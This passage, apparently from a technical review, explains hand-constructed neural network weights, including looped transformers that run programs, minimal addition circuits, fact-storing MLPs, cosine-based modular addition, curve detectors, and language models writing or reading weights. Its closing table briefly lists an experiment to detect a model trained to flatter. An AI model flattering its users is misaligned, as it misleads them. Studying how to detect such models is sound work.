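With a loop, a designer can also write weights that run any program. An ordinary computer's processor repeats a short cycle. It fetches the instruction whose address is in a register called the program counter, reads the numbers the instruction refers to, does some arithmetic, writes the result back to memory and updates the counter. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) worked out how a transformer can carry out each of these steps.

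"Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers" divides the positions of the input into three areas. One holds the program, with one instruction at each position, another holds the memory, and a small scratchpad holds the program counter and the numbers in use. Each pass through the layers carries out one instruction, and the network's output becomes its next input.

Every position carries its address in binary, with +1 and −1 in place of 1 and 0. With eight positions, address 5 is 101 in binary, or (+1, −1, +1). If the program counter holds the same three numbers, its dot product with address 5 is 3, and its dot product with any other address is at most 1. Multiplying these scores by ten gives 30 and at most 10, so softmax puts almost no weight on the wrong addresses. Reading a number from memory works the same way, except that the address comes from the instruction.

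Giannou and colleagues use the same matrix for queries and keys, so the scratchpad's query matches its own key as well as the key of the memory position to be read. The head therefore returns the average of the two contents. If the scratchpad holds 3 and the memory position holds 8, the head writes 5.5 into a spare entry. The MLP then adds twice the difference between 5.5 and 3 to the scratchpad's old value, which gives 3 + 5 = 8.

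Their processor has only one instruction, SUBLEQ, short for "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". It subtracts the number at address *a* from the number at address *b* and stores the result at *b*. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction *c*. Otherwise it continues to the next instruction. The MLP layers do the subtraction, test the sign and choose the new program counter.

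Programmers can build every other operation from SUBLEQ. To add 3 to 5, a program can subtract the 3 from a spare cell that holds 0, leaving −3, and then subtract the −3 from the 5, which gives 8. A third instruction resets the spare cell to zero by subtracting it from itself. Given unlimited memory, a machine with this one instruction can compute anything that any computer can.

The network that runs SUBLEQ has nine layers and two heads per layer. Giannou and colleagues also gave weights for 13-layer networks that invert matrices or carry out gradient descent. These are mathematical constructions with proofs, and they report no running speeds. Their main point about size is that the loop keeps the depth the same for a program of any length, while without it every extra line of code would need more layers. The width still grows a little, because longer programs need longer addresses. According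 to *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024), a 23-layer MLP in a loop can also run SUBLEQ, so attention is optional.

### Loom: C programs in eight layers

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) presents a usable computer built from transformer weights, which Turkcan worked out by hand, without training. It runs 22 instructions in eight layers. These include addition, bitwise logic, shifts, jumps, and reading or writing at a computed address. A compiler translates a subset of C into these instructions.

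In its default configuration, Loom has 1,024 positions with 155 entries each. The scratchpad takes 32 positions, memory 64 and the program up to 928. Each memory position holds one 8-bit number. Loom fits so many instructions into eight layers because it turns each one into a subtraction. Adding 3 to 5, which took three SUBLEQ instructions, takes one pass.

1. Layer 1 fetches the instruction at the program counter.
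2. Layer 2 reads 5 and 3 from memory with separate heads. Its MLP recognises the instruction as an addition and replaces 3 with −3.
3. Layer 3 follows pointers, which this instruction does not use, and rounds the scratchpad values back to exactly +1 or −1.
4. Layer 4 subtracts, and 5 − (−3) gives 8.
5. Layer 5 writes the 8 to memory.
6. Layer 6 works out whether to jump and adds one to the program counter.
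7. Layer 7 chooses between the next instruction and the jump target.
8. Layer 8 rounds memory and the program counter to +1 or −1, so that small errors do not build up over thousands of passes.

Subtraction normally involves carrying from one binary digit to the next, which would take several layers. In layer 4, Turkcan avoids this by computing every digit directly. For the digit worth *P*, the MLP takes the difference *D* between the two numbers, counting only the digits worth *P* or less. The result's digit is 1 if *D* lies between −*P* and −1 or between *P* and 2*P* − 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, in 5 − (−3), the last four binary digits of 5 are 0101, and those of −3 are 1101, or 13 if read as an ordinary number. For the digit worth 8, *D* is 5 − 13 = −8, which lies between −8 and −1, so the digit is 1. For the digit worth 4, the last three digits are 101 in both numbers, so *D* is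 0 and the digit is 0. All the other digits are also 0, so the answer is 1000, or 8. Finding *D*'s range takes three yes-or-no thresholds. Each threshold takes two neurons, because for a whole number *t*, ReLU(*t* + 1) − ReLU(*t*) is 1 if *t* is at least zero and 0 if not (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero). That makes six neurons per digit. Turkcan checked the result for all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

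Only about 8,000 of the default network's 4.7 million weights are not zero, and those take 27 different values. Turkcan ran 111 tests, 50 of them on compiled C programs of up to 1,000 steps, and the network's results always matched those of an ordinary program that interprets the same instructions. The larger demonstrations include a Sudoku solver with 284 instructions, a game of Snake with 210 and a simple first-person shooter with 531.

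Loom is very slow. One pass takes about 10 milliseconds on a gaming graphics card, so it carries out about 100 instructions a second. Snake needs about 84 instructions per move, which takes most of a second, and the shooter needs about 500 per frame, which takes about five seconds. Turkcan supplies the ordinary interpreter for faster play. The network also mishandles some cases. If a pointer refers to an address outside memory, attention selects an unintended position, with no error message. If a value occurs twice in memory, the instruction that searches for it returns the average of the matching addresses, which may be the address of something else.

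### Percepta: a trace that only grows

The company Percepta instead let each generated token record part of a step. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer whose weights hold an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set into which compilers can translate C and many other languages. According to Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026), the transformer runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps.

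The program goes into the input as tokens. A program that adds 3 and 5 has instructions to push 3 onto a stack, push 5, add the top two numbers and print the result. The network then generates a trace of the program's execution, with at most five tokens for each instruction. The trace for this program records a 3, a 5, an 8, the output and a halt.

A language model cannot change a token after writing it, so this machine cannot overwrite memory. It finds the current state by looking back through the trace. To count the numbers on the stack, a head averages the changes so far and the network multiplies the average by the number of steps. After two pushes and an addition, the changes are +1, +1 and −1, so the average is 1/3, and multiplying by 3 gives 1. To read memory address *i*, a head has to find the latest step that wrote to *i*.

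In an ordinary transformer, each of these look-backs compares the new token with every earlier one, so after a million tokens, each new token requires a million comparisons per head. Percepta avoids this by giving each head queries and keys with only two entries. The key of a step that wrote to address *j* is (2*j*, −*j*²), and the query for address *i* is (*i*, 1). Their dot product is 2*ij* − *j*², which is largest when *j* equals *i*. For *i* = 3, the scores of addresses 1 to 5 are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. (Tzamos prints the second entry as *j*², without the minus sign, which would make the largest address always score highest.) Two writes to the same address get the same key, so the machine also needs to favour the later one. A tiny bonus that grows with each step would be enough, though Tzamos does not explain how Percepta does it.

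A key with two entries is a point on a plane, and the query is a direction. The head picks the point furthest in that direction, which must lie on the outer edge of the cloud of points, its convex hull. Along this edge, the score rises to a single peak and then falls, so a search can compare two neighbouring points halfway along, discard the half that cannot contain the peak, and repeat. With a million points, this takes about twenty rounds. Keys with a single entry would not work, because the head could only pick the largest or smallest. With more than three entries, the search loses much of its advantage. The search also depends on hard attention, and Tzamos does not know whether exact softmax could be made as fast.

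The network has seven layers, 18 heads per layer and 36 entries in the residual stream. Based on the code that Tzamos prints, it has about 64,000 weights, not counting the vocabulary tables. On an ordinary processor it generates more than 30,000 tokens a second. That amounts to at least 6,000 instructions a second, about sixty times Loom's speed on a graphics card. Its main test was a compiled Sudoku solver. Tzamos reports that it solved every puzzle in the benchmarks and took under three minutes on a famously difficult one by Arto Inkala.

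It is less clear than in Loom's case how far Percepta wrote these weights rather than training them. On Loom's project page, Turkcan points out that Percepta's post describes the interpreter both as implemented in the weights and as learned by the model. But Tzamos mentions "compilation machinery" that generated the weights, and Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, lists them as constructed.

### What it means that any program can run

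These machines meet the existence test for programs, because one transformer with fixed weights can run any program whose data fit in its memory. Loom and the work of Giannou and colleagues also meet the writing test, because people produced every weight from a description of a processor.

Loom is of limited use for designing AI because someone still has to write the programs it runs. Its weights are the same whether it plays Snake or solves a Sudoku, and only the instructions in its input, compiled from C, change. Tracr and ALTA also need a person to write the program, but their compilers put it into the weights. Loom therefore does not help with recognising handwritten digits, for which nobody can write down the rule. One could train a digit recogniser, copy its weights into a C program as a long list of numbers and run that on a large enough version of Loom, but the ability to recognise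 digits would still come from training. Similarly, a person set every weight in the gradient descent network of Giannou and colleagues, but anything it learns about a task comes from the examples in its input.

This is true of every computer, and computers are still useful, but a processor written into weights has to offer something that the processor underneath it does not. Tzamos argues that it does. Language models make mistakes in long calculations, so they write a program and hand it to an external interpreter. Tzamos compares this to humans building aeroplanes, which does not give humans the ability to fly. A model with a computer inside would carry out the calculation itself and show every step in its output, whereas an external tool returns only a result. Tzamos also hopes that developers will compile programs directly into a model's weights and add new abilities one at a time, as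 programmers add software libraries.

The visible steps are a weak argument, since an ordinary interpreter can print its steps too. Sah gives more practical reasons. Calling an external tool interrupts text generation. Some models also run on isolated machines or under strict rules, where letting them run outside code gives attackers another way in. But Sah's own comparison shows that calling Python adds no weights to the model and doesn't change its language ability.

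Whether built-in execution is faster than calling a tool depends on the length of the calculation. Starting a Python interpreter might take twenty milliseconds, and Percepta's machine could carry out more than a hundred instructions in that time, so built-in execution could be faster for very short calculations. For anything longer, the tool is much faster, because compiled code on the same processor runs at a billion or more instructions a second. At 30,000 tokens a second, Percepta's machine executed at most a few million instructions in its three minutes of Sudoku, which compiled code would finish in milliseconds.

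A built-in computer can save a language model a tool call only if it is part of that model. Sah describes Percepta's machine as a dedicated virtual machine, not a general language model, and Loom has no language ability either. Others have since compiled processors into trained Qwen models, as *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) reports.

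## Circuits set by hand without a compiler

Turkcan could write Loom's weights because engineers have known for decades how a processor works. Other researchers have set weights by hand for a single task, such as adding two numbers or detecting a curve in a picture. Some already knew the method. In other cases someone trained a network, worked out how it did the task, and then wrote new weights that use the same method. It matters for design whether studying trained networks can reveal methods that nobody could state beforehand.

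### Adding ten-digit numbers

To build an addition circuit by hand, a designer can start from the method children learn at school. In 2026 Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters (weights), and Codex produced one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then started an open contest called AdderBoard. An entry must get at least 99 per cent of 10,000 random sums right and write the answer one digit at a time, and the code that runs the network may not do any of the adding. AdderBoard ranks networks with hand-set weights separately from networks whose weights came from a general training algorithm. In April 2026 the parameter counts were as follows.

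| Rank | Hand-set | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 62 |
| 2 | 12 | 67 |
| 5 | 28 | 89 |
| 10 | 66 | 262 |

All but one of these eight networks got every test sum right.

*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* is a first-hand account of one hand-set entry, with 36 parameters. The method it describes differs from the one children learn, because it never carries. One attention head has weights that fall tenfold with each position, which gives every digit its power of ten. The network multiplies each digit by its power, and a later head combines the results into the whole sum, held as one number. (Heads average instead of adding, so the network scales the numbers it compares with the sum by the same factor.)

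For 58 + 67, the total is 50 + 8 + 60 + 7 = 125, which the network then turns back into digits. It divides the remaining total by the current place value, and each candidate digit's score is minus the distance between that result and the digit plus one half. Each digit the network writes counts as negative, which subtracts its value from the total.

| Place | Remaining total | In units of the place | Scores of nearby digits | Digit written |
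|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 125 | 1.25 | 0: −0.75, 1: −0.25, 2: −1.25 | 1 |
| Tens | 25 | 2.5 | 1: −1, 2: 0, 3: −1 | 2 |
| Ones | 5 | 5 | 4: −0.5, 5: −0.5, 6: −1.5 | tie |

The tie always occurs at the last place, where nothing remains after the decimal point, so the designer has to add a small upward correction there. The sum can have eleven digits, but ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers hold only about seven, so the network has to run in double precision. The designer doubts that training could find these weights, partly because almost nobody trains in double precision.

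The trained entries are larger. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) got one down to 57 parameters, compared with 36 to 40 for the hand-set networks. Zarechnev called this difference the "discoverability gap", meaning the extra parameters needed when gradient descent has to find the solution. The trained network is almost six times as large as the later ten-parameter entry.

These ratios depend heavily on what one counts. The 36-parameter network has 95 nonzero numbers when all its matrices are written out. Its builder leaves out the identity matrices to get 36, and thinks looser conventions could bring the count to about 12. AdderBoard counts a reused number only once and does not count fixed position encodings. The four smallest hand-set entries use a position encoding that repeats every 19 positions, which suits this task and adds nothing to their parameter counts.

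The trained networks were also partly designed. Starting from a 242-parameter network, Zarechnev and Claude repeatedly looked for patterns in the trained weights and built them into the next architecture. In one network, training had placed the ten digits on an ellipse whose axes differed by half a per cent, so they made it a circle and saved a parameter. They also added training sums with long chains of carries, which are rare among random sums. All three training runs of a 74-parameter network then succeeded, whereas only about one run in ten had succeeded at 75 parameters. Training set every number in the 57-parameter network, but people and a language model had chosen its architecture.

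### Storing facts

No rule gives a country's capital, so the full specification for a network that stores such facts is the list itself. The designer has to fit that list into as few weights as possible. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) treats a fact as a pair of vectors, a key (for "France", say) and a value (for "Paris"). An MLP stores the fact if its output for the key has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other value.

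This construction uses a gated MLP, a type common in current language models. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one of them (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. In the simplest example, every input vector, or key, has a 1 in one entry, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. With three entries there are six such keys. Suppose the MLP must return 7 for the key (1, −1, 0) and 4 for (1, 0, −1).

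The first neuron's gate is the first entry of the key, with negative numbers replaced by zero. The neuron multiplies this gate by a weighted sum of the key's entries, using the weights 0, −7 and −4. For (1, −1, 0) the gate is 1 and the sum is (−7) × (−1) = 7, so the neuron returns 7. For (1, 0, −1) it returns (−4) × (−1) = 4. The other two neurons use the second and third entries as gates. Those entries are zero or negative in both keys, so these neurons return 0. The position of the 1 in the key selects a neuron, and the position of the −1 selects one of that neuron's weights.

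This takes one weight per fact, plus the weights for the gates. With 1,000 entries in the key, 1,000 neurons store 999,000 numbers. That covers the three-digit multiplication table from the first section, apart from the squares, and uses two million weights instead of four billion.

Keys inside a language model do not have this form. For general keys, Dugan and colleagues fill the gates with random numbers and then solve a system of linear equations for the other weights, with one equation for each fact. A solution exists for nearly any set of keys, as long as the number of entries in a key times the number of neurons is at least the number of facts.

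The example returns a single number, but a value is a vector, and computing each entry with its own group of neurons would make the MLP too large. The MLP therefore produces a short code for the value, and a random matrix expands the code to full length. The code can be short because codes for different values may overlap (a case of superposition), so its length grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible values. The overlap distorts the output slightly, but the right value still has the largest dot product with it. Choosing one of 1,024 values takes ten bits, so storing a thousand such facts takes at least 10,000 bits. If the values are well separated, the size of these MLPs grows at the same rate as that minimum, so no method could do much better as the number of facts grows.

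A constructed MLP is about twenty times the size of one that gradient descent trained on the same facts, though it is 5 to 150 times smaller than the best earlier construction. When Dugan and colleagues kept their two-part plan but let gradient descent choose the numbers in both parts, the ratio fell to about four. So much of the extra size comes from the random numbers rather than the plan. They also devised a measure of how easily the values can be told apart, which accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation in the size needed, in both trained and constructed MLPs. This suggests that the same constraints apply to both, but not that both use the same mechanism.

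Dugan and colleagues tested the constructed MLPs inside a transformer on a task in which the input is a string of junk tokens containing one key, and the network must output the key's value. After some changes to the architecture, they could train a one-layer transformer around a constructed MLP so that it recalled at least 99 per cent of the facts. They then replaced that MLP with another that held different facts. Without further training, the transformer gave the new answers, and its error on the other tokens rose by only about 3 per cent. When they changed a tenth of the facts, this swap scored twice as well as the leading methods for editing facts in trained weights.

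This is only a modest success on the combination test, because the trained part had learned to work with a constructed MLP from the start. MLPs that packed in more facts were also harder for the rest of the transformer to use, because their output changed more sharply in response to small changes in the input. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, have since designed a construction that works inside transformer blocks with 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than earlier ones. Language models have so far had less success at constructing weights that store facts. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026), a Transformer that Claude Opus 5.5 filled with facts answered science questions less accurately than a keyword search over the same sentences.

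Nobody could label the individual weights of these MLPs, and many are deliberately random. The designer knows the mechanism and what the whole table holds, but has to solve the equations again to change a fact.

### Adding in a circle

A designer could have built all of these adders and fact tables without looking inside a trained network, but the design for modular addition came from studying trained networks. Modular addition wraps round, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus *p* of 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4, and 3 + 4 = 7 wraps round to 2. A programmer would add the numbers and take the remainder, or look the answer up in a table of 25 pairs, whereas small trained networks use cosines.

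To add *a* and *b* modulo *p*, the network scores each possible answer *c* by summing cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*) over several whole numbers *k*, called frequencies. With *p* = 5 there are two frequencies, 1 and 2, and 2π/5 is an angle of 72 degrees. For *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, the answer *c* = 2 gets a score of 2, and the other four answers each get −0.5.

| Answer *c* | *a* + *b* − *c* | Cosine for *k* = 1 | Cosine for *k* = 2 | Score |
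|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

At the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 5, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. At any other answer the cosines add up to −1/2. One frequency would be enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only narrowly if the modulus is large. With *p* = 97, the right answer would score 1 and a neighbouring answer 0.998. With all 48 frequencies, the right answer scores 48 and every other answer scores −1/2.

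A network receives *a* and *b* separately but needs the cosine of their sum. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for weights that compute this cosine in an MLP with one layer of neurons, each of which squares its input. The network's input has a yes-or-no entry for each possible value of *a* and of *b*. Each neuron has a frequency *k* and three phases (shifts), φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃.

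- The weight from the entry for *a* is cos(2π*ka*/*p* + φ₁).
- The weight from the entry for *b* is cos(2π*kb*/*p* + φ₂).
- The weight to the answer *c* is cos(2π*kc*/*p* + φ₃), where φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂.

The neuron adds the first two cosines and squares the result. The square contains twice their product, and since 2 cos *x* cos *y* = cos(*x* + *y*) + cos(*x* − *y*), the output contains a cosine of *a* + *b*. Multiplying by the output weight applies the same identity again and yields half of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), the term that the score needs. The phases cancel in this term because φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. They do not cancel in the other terms that the square produces, such as those in *a* − *b*. If many neurons share a frequency but have different phases, these unwanted terms average out while the wanted ones add up.

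Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random, so the unwanted terms cancel only approximately, and accuracy rises with the number of neurons. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes Gromov's network as exact in the limit of infinite width. With evenly spaced phases, six neurons per frequency are enough to cancel the unwanted terms exactly, if φ₁ increases in steps of 60 degrees and φ₂ is −2φ₁. The table shows the six neurons for *k* = 1 on the sum 3 + 4.

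| φ₁ | φ₂ | Neuron's output | Contribution to answer 2 | Contribution to answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 60° | −120° | 0.76 | 0.08 | −0.70 |
| 120° | −240° | 2.50 | 2.29 | −0.26 |
| 180° | −360° | 1.25 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 240° | −480° | 1.17 | −0.12 | 1.07 |
| 300° | −600° | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 3.00 | 0.93 |

The totals are exactly three times the cosines for *k* = 1 in the earlier table, which are 1 and 0.309. Six more neurons handle *k* = 2, and the twelve together give the right answer a score of 6 and every other answer −1.5. For *p* = 97 the same design takes 288 neurons, while a lookup table with one neuron per input pair would take 9,409.

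In Gromov's experiments, trained networks of the same shape arrived at the same periodic weights. They reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than the formula with its random phases, because gradient descent had tuned the phases until they nearly satisfied φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends the formula to sums of more than two numbers, and training on sums of four numbers modulo 11 produced similar weights. In Gromov's tests, the formula's weights also worked with ReLU neurons, though only at a greater width, and Gromov has no proof for that case.

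The trigonometry here is centuries old, but programmers had no reason to add whole numbers this way, and the idea came from trained networks. Alethea Power and colleagues found that a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic could fit its training examples perfectly and only much later start to get new sums right, an effect they named grokking. In 2022 Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum analyzed such a network and found that it used cosines to add. Gromov's formula followed a few months later and cites their analysis.

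People can extend a method they found in a trained network beyond what that network does. Gromov could train networks to multiply with a modulus but had no formula for the weights. When the modulus is prime, though, multiplication can be turned into addition. With *p* = 5, every number except 0 is a power of 2: 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2³ = 8, which wraps round to 3. To multiply 3 by 4, a designer adds their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5, which wraps round to 1 because the exponents repeat every four steps. The result is 2¹ = 2, which is correct because 3 × 4 = 12 also wraps round to 2. A designer can therefore reuse the cosine weights on the exponents and treat 0 separately.

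### Curve detectors

Modular addition has one right answer for every input, so anyone can check the whole method. Recognising a curve in a photograph is less clear-cut, and *Curve Detectors* calls it arguably unsolved in classical computer vision, where people wrote the programs themselves. InceptionV1, an image classifier trained by Google, nevertheless has ten neurons in one layer that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. Drawings of simple curves raised their activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above average, while colour, brightness and texture had little effect.

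Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI traced how the earlier layers feed these ten neurons. Filters in the first layers respond to an edge at a particular angle in a small patch of the image. Later layers join edges into lines, lines into short curves, and short curves and lines into longer curves. The weights between two layers follow the tangent of the shape, its direction at each point. To detect an arch, for instance, a neuron needs positive weights from horizontal lines at the top, rising lines on the left and falling lines on the right.

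Olah then rewrote the circuit from scratch. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) calls this a "clean room reimplementation", a programmers' term for rebuilding software from a description without copying the code. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and Olah set them without looking at the original network's weights. This was manageable because most of the neurons are rotated copies of one another, so Olah had to work out the weights for only one orientation and the program could produce the rest.

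*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the hand-written neurons with the trained ones on drawn curves and found that their responses roughly agreed across a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the description of the mechanism was right, because weights based on a misunderstanding by Olah of how lines combine into curves would hardly have responded to the same drawings. However, the hand-written neurons are not robust to colour and texture, and a drawn curve varies in little besides its radius and orientation. Agreement on drawings therefore does not settle how well InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the hand-written neurons in place of its own. In the trained network, the neurons that build up shapes also take in more information about texture with each layer, and nobody had a description of that as short as the one for tangents.

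The description of the curves was incomplete. For years, the ten neurons were the known family of curve detectors in that layer, but they leave gaps at some orientations. Gorton (2024) searched the early layers of InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, which are used to find meaningful combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and found curve features outside the known family. Someone who had rebuilt the layer from the ten neurons alone would have left out these features without noticing.

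## Weights written directly by language models

Olah worked out what each layer of the curve circuit should compute, then wrote a program that filled in the weights. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a language model could do both jobs. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the rules of a simple video game and a network whose weights were all zero, and Astra produced weights that played the game. They also showed Astra the weights of trained networks and asked it to describe what the networks did or to improve them. They used the term "weight-space programming" for a language model reading or writing another network's weights by reasoning about what the weights compute, without gradient training.

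### Naming a game from 17,253 numbers

Takehi and colleagues took four small networks, each trained to play one game (Breakout, Freeway, Pac-Man or Pong), and put all 17,253 weights of a network into Astra's prompt as plain numbers. Astra had no tools and could not run the network. It named the right game all four times.

The input layer explains most of this. The network receives five copies of the ten-by-ten board, one for each kind of object, such as the player, moving objects or obstacles. Each of these 500 inputs has a weight to each of 32 neurons, so 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights correspond to a known square and a known kind of object. Training hardly changes the weights of an input that is never active. In Breakout the paddle stays in the bottom row, so only the bottom row of the "player" grid ends up with large weights.

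In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) computed the size of each input's weights with three lines of Python and drew the result as a heatmap. Goedecke thinks most people could recognise at least three of the four games from the heatmaps, and that a smart human researcher could have done everything Astra did. Astra did the arithmetic without Python, which Goedecke considers superhuman mental arithmetic but not superhuman research.

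Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the test in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were right every time, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models were using the weights and not guessing. The researchers then trained networks on three games of their own. In Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but wrongly concluded that the player catches a mole by stepping on it, when the player has to stand still and choose "do nothing". In a game where a spaceship shoots at a falling asteroid, it never identified that the ship was firing. It did better on a shooting game, where in one run of three it inferred that "up" and "down" must fire shots, since the player never leaves the middle row.

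In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) reached a similar view with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude Opus 5.5 could tell from stored statistics that a network had stopped training after about three steps, but Ahmed attributes its answers to local arithmetic and prior knowledge of public datasets rather than to tracing the computation through the layers.

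No model in these experiments found a new method, whereas people found one when they studied networks trained on modular addition.

### Writing networks that play games

Takehi and colleagues' writing experiment used three games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Astra received the rules and had to return all 20,486 weights of a network in a single reply, with no code and no practice games. They compared its networks with ones of the same shape trained by PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that lets a network play and adjusts its weights to favour moves that earned points. Astra's networks outscored those trained for 100 million steps in all three games, but outscored those trained for 500 million steps only in Breakout. The last column gives the average scores when the Turing Institute researchers had Astra write the networks again.

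| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 500 million steps | Written by Astra, repeat runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 25.3 | 457 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 55.2 | 66 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 88.9 | 26 |

The Breakout score is probably low for PPO. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* cites another group's tuned PPO, which reached about 679 on the same game, though the two set-ups may differ.

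Astra's Breakout network predicts where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. The ball moves diagonally, so a ball in column 3 that is four rows above the paddle and moving right will land in column 7. Two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four compute where it will land, including bounces off the walls, and the next layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. Only 815 of its weights are nonzero, and those leading into the second layer are so large (200 to 1,000) that its neurons are always fully on or fully off. A network trained with PPO uses nearly all of its weights, and half of them are smaller than 0.08.

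This makes a written network easy to read back. The Turing Institute researchers gave the Breakout weights to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in separate sessions, told them not to run the network, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The two models also translated three weaker networks, and those programs matched the networks in every state too, including where the networks made mistakes.

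Astra could have memorised a Breakout network from its training data, so the researchers also asked it for networks that play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. These networks averaged 515 points, while the network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra must have worked from the rules.

The researchers also asked several models to write the same strategy in Python. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored about 31. Astra, released in September, wrote networks that scored between half and two-thirds as high as its programs. Models therefore learned to program these games before they learned to put the program into weights, and every model's programs still score higher than its networks.

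Takehi and colleagues let Astra use Python to write a network of 1.5 million weights that plays Go on a nine-by-nine board. Its features are ones that any Go player knows, such as whether a group of stones is one move from capture. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that a network Astra wrote without running it won 54 to 55 per cent of its games against two small PPO networks, but only 26 to 43 per cent against a PPO network of its own size. With 50 test runs, Astra's network won 81 to 84 per cent against the small networks and 70 to 79 per cent against the large one.

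### Stopping a language model from looping

The result that drew most attention involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to improve the model's mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

The small model's main problem was repeating the same few lines of reasoning, and 93 per cent of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) used the released logs to reconstruct how Astra fixed this.

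1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran the model on all eight and recorded the residual stream at one layer.
2. It averaged the vectors from the looping texts, subtracted the average from the productive ones and scaled the difference to length one. This gave a "loop direction", the way the stream shifts when the model repeats itself.
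3. Astra took the fixed vector that each MLP neuron adds to the stream, measured how far it points along the loop direction and subtracted six times that amount. A neuron that used to add 0.5 along the loop direction now adds 0.5 − 3, or −2.5, and so pushes the model away from looping.
4. It did this only for the 64 neurons in each of two layers that contributed most to looping. Each vector has 1,024 entries, which makes 131,072 changed weights.

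Astra chose the factor of six and the 64 neurons by trial and error on practice problems. Removing the loop direction from every neuron in both layers raised accuracy from about 9 to 33 per cent, and the final edit reached 55 per cent. The same treatment with a random direction gave 12.5 per cent. After the edit, only 33 per cent of the MATH-500 answers hit the token limit, and the model's score on an instruction-following test tripled.

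Goedecke argues that the small model was never bad at mathematics as such, and that Astra used steering, a standard method that a competent researcher would have tried. The evidence supports this. The same attempt on Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, raised its score only from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent at best. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* also reports Curtis Pyke's finding that the gain on Qwen shrinks sharply under other settings for how the model picks its next token.

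Part of the job does not need a language model. Barry noticed that choosing which neurons to change, and by how much, is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Astra had spent about eight hours on this choice. Barry's solver took a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights, and the edited model scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, against 50.9 with Astra's edit in the same test. When a simple repetition detector replaced Astra's hand-written texts, the score was still 47.8. Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, built a fixed procedure that diagnoses a damaged network and picks a repair. It picked correctly in 83.3 per cent of cases, against 33.3 per cent for a language model with 27 billion weights and the same tools. Yao also proved that a repair to one layer can only recombine what the earlier layers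 compute, so it cannot supply information that those layers lack.

### What the experiments measured

Takehi and colleagues released the complete logs of their experiments, which let others check them closely. Maier went through all eight and separated the outcomes measured over many trials from those that rest on a few correct answers. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objected that the experiments shouldn't be treated as showing one ability, because they differ too much in what Astra could use. The table combines both analyses.

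| Experiment | Weights in the network | Python | Running the network | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game | 17,000 | no | no | 4 of 4 | few cases |
| Name the shape that an image generator draws | 24,000 | no | no | 3 of 3 | few cases |
| Name the language a small model learned | 7.2 million | yes | no | 6 of 6 | few cases |
| Spot the model trained to flatter | 270 million | yes | no | 0 of 4 | few cases |
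| The same, seeing attention patterns | 270 million | yes | up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 | few cases |
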